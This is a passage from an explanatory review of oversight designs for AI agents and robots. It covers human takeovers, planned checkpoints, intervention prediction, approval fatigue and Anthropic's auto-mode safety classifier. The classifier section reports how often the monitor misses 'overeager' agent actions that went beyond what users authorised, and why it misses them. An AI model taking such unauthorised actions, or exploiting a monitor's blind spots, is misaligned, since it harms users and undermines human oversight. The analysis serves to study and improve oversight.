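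The researchers compared UniIntervene++ with HIL-SERL, which relies on human takeovers, on five real tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 tests (89.7%) and HIL-SERL in 251 (83.7%). A person controlled the robot arm for 0.77% of the training steps with UniIntervene++ and 54% with HIL-SERL.

With UniIntervene++, software or a person still intervened in 56% of steps. Software had taken over nearly all of the helping, so less human intervention doesn't mean the robot needed less help. On one task, though, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved. Lin and colleagues tried removing the planning program on two tasks, and the robot learned neither. Someone has to write that program and supply a successful run, so part of the human effort moves to an earlier stage.

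The 0.77% also excludes the time a person spent watching in case she had to take over. Someone who watches the system but controls fewer than one step in a hundred has much the same job as the safety driver in Tempe, and her attention will probably lapse for the same reasons.

### Checks at planned points

For computer agents, designers can also schedule requests in advance. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use real agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any time.

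The most common error was a mismatch between the actions the agent listed and those it took. In one travel task, the agent's list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. If the agent relies on its list, nothing prompts it to ask about the date. A planned check could still expose the error because it is scheduled according to the agent's usual error rate, not its current confidence.

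The participants mostly dealt with errors in the same order. They confirmed whether the result was right, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for a check at step j when the last verified step was i:

check + P(no error)·(time for the rest) + Σ P(first error at m)·(search + correction + redo from m to j + time for the rest).

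The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The "time for the rest" starts from the last step the user knows is correct. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total.

A check partway through a task saves time mainly when the agent makes a mistake early. In the shopping task, each of the eight steps took 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user finds it at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user finds it at a check after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes in step 8, the check after step 4 only adds time.

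Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They took an average of 229 seconds per task with planned checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Planned checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the planned checks.

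The trials in this comparison all contained an error, so the saving would be smaller for an agent that often makes no errors. The researchers assumed that each shopping step was right 87.5% of the time, which gives a 34% chance that all eight steps are correct. At 99% per step, the chance is 92%, and most checks would interrupt the user without finding an error. The study also had no condition in which people could interrupt whenever they liked, so it doesn't show whether planned checks work better than human interruption or improve results when combined with it.

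The model assumes that a user who checks a step sees any error in it, and it treats everything before a successful check as correct. But in five of the 40 trials with real agents, people failed to identify an existing error. Missing an error at a checkpoint may make it harder to find later, because the user will start her next search after that checkpoint. The model also counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

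### Predicting when a user will step in

Guo and colleagues tried to time requests by predicting when a particular user would intervene. They trained models on CowCorpus, the recordings from their web study, leaving out the hands-off users. At each step, the model used the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action to predict whether the user would step in.

Their best model, a version of Google's Gemma, was right on 85.3% of the 251 test steps. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would have scored the same, because users stepped in at only 37 of those steps. Together with the model's other published scores, this implies that it correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions, missed the other 29, and predicted eight that did not occur. The model scored only 23.9% before training, so the large improvement that the researchers report mostly reflects a low starting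 point.

The model did better on a timing score from 0 to 1, which rewards predicting an intervention at the exact step and penalises false predictions more heavily the earlier they come. It scored 0.303, compared with 0.151 for always predicting an intervention and 0 for never predicting one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293 without any training on these users. The published formula would give about 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention, so the researchers must have applied another rule to missed interventions. The comparison suggests that the trained model can predict timing to some extent, but it would still miss most of the moments when a user wanted to step in.

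The researchers then built the predictor into PlowPilot, a browser agent that works like CowPilot except that it prompts the user only when the model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people used it and rated it on six questions, such as whether they felt in control and whether the agent saved them time. On average, their ratings were 36.8% higher than those for CowPilot.

This is encouraging evidence that people like the new arrangement, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors or completed more tasks. Only four of the 16 participants had taken part in the original study, and those four had chosen to return. The other 12 had never used CowPilot, so they couldn't compare the two. The newcomers and the returning users seem to have differed on two of the six questions by more than chance would usually explain. People may also have liked seeing fewer prompts, whether or not the prompts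 were better timed. Testing this would require a version that prompts equally often but at random times.

A deeper problem is that the training data records when people stepped in, not when the agent was wrong, so an error that a user overlooked is labeled as a moment when the agent should continue. A predictor trained on this data can spare users some questions, but they still need a stop button for errors where it predicts no intervention.

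### Approval prompts and fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people who answer many permission prompts stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's prompts, slightly below the 97% in the company's later post. The company's test with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of inattention than either percentage.

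Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic decisions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later. A separate AI model, the *classifier*, checks most other actions, including system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It assesses what each action would actually do and whether the user authorised it.

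The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, then a slower stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
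|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic thus accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms. Out of 1,000 ordinary actions, the filter alone would block 85, and the two stages together would block four. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on them.

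In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, a mistake the user would not have made. Anthropic says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. This takes less of her attention than approving every command, but she would still have to notice a harmless-looking mistake, such as the wrong museum date, herself.

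### Which arrangement suits which conditions

For the museum tickets, a sensible design would give the user a stop button throughout, have the agent ask if it can't tell which Saturday she means, and require her approval before payment, with the date shown beside her original request. Someone running 20 coding agents can't follow any of them closely and has to leave most checks to software. Nobody has compared all these arrangements on the same tasks, so the table is partly inference.

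| Arrangement | Speed | Reversibility | Error rate | User's own information | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption by a watching user | Slow enough to follow | Errors stay fixable long enough for her to react | High enough to keep her alert | Decisive, if the error shows on screen | One |
| Requests when the agent has doubts | Any, if the agent can safely wait | Any, if it asks before acting | Low, with hard cases it can recognise | Helps only when it asks | Several, if requests are rare |
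| Checks at planned points | Too long or dull to watch throughout | Reversible between checks | Moderate, with early errors that spread | Useful, because she sees results the agent had no doubts about | A few |
| Approval before selected actions | Any, if the agent can safely wait | Irreversible | Any, if such actions are few | Useful, if the prompt shows the facts she can check | Several, until prompts pile up |
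| Automatic checks with the user as backstop | Too fast for a person | Irreversible or costly | Low, among many harmless actions | Mostly unavailable to the checker | Many |
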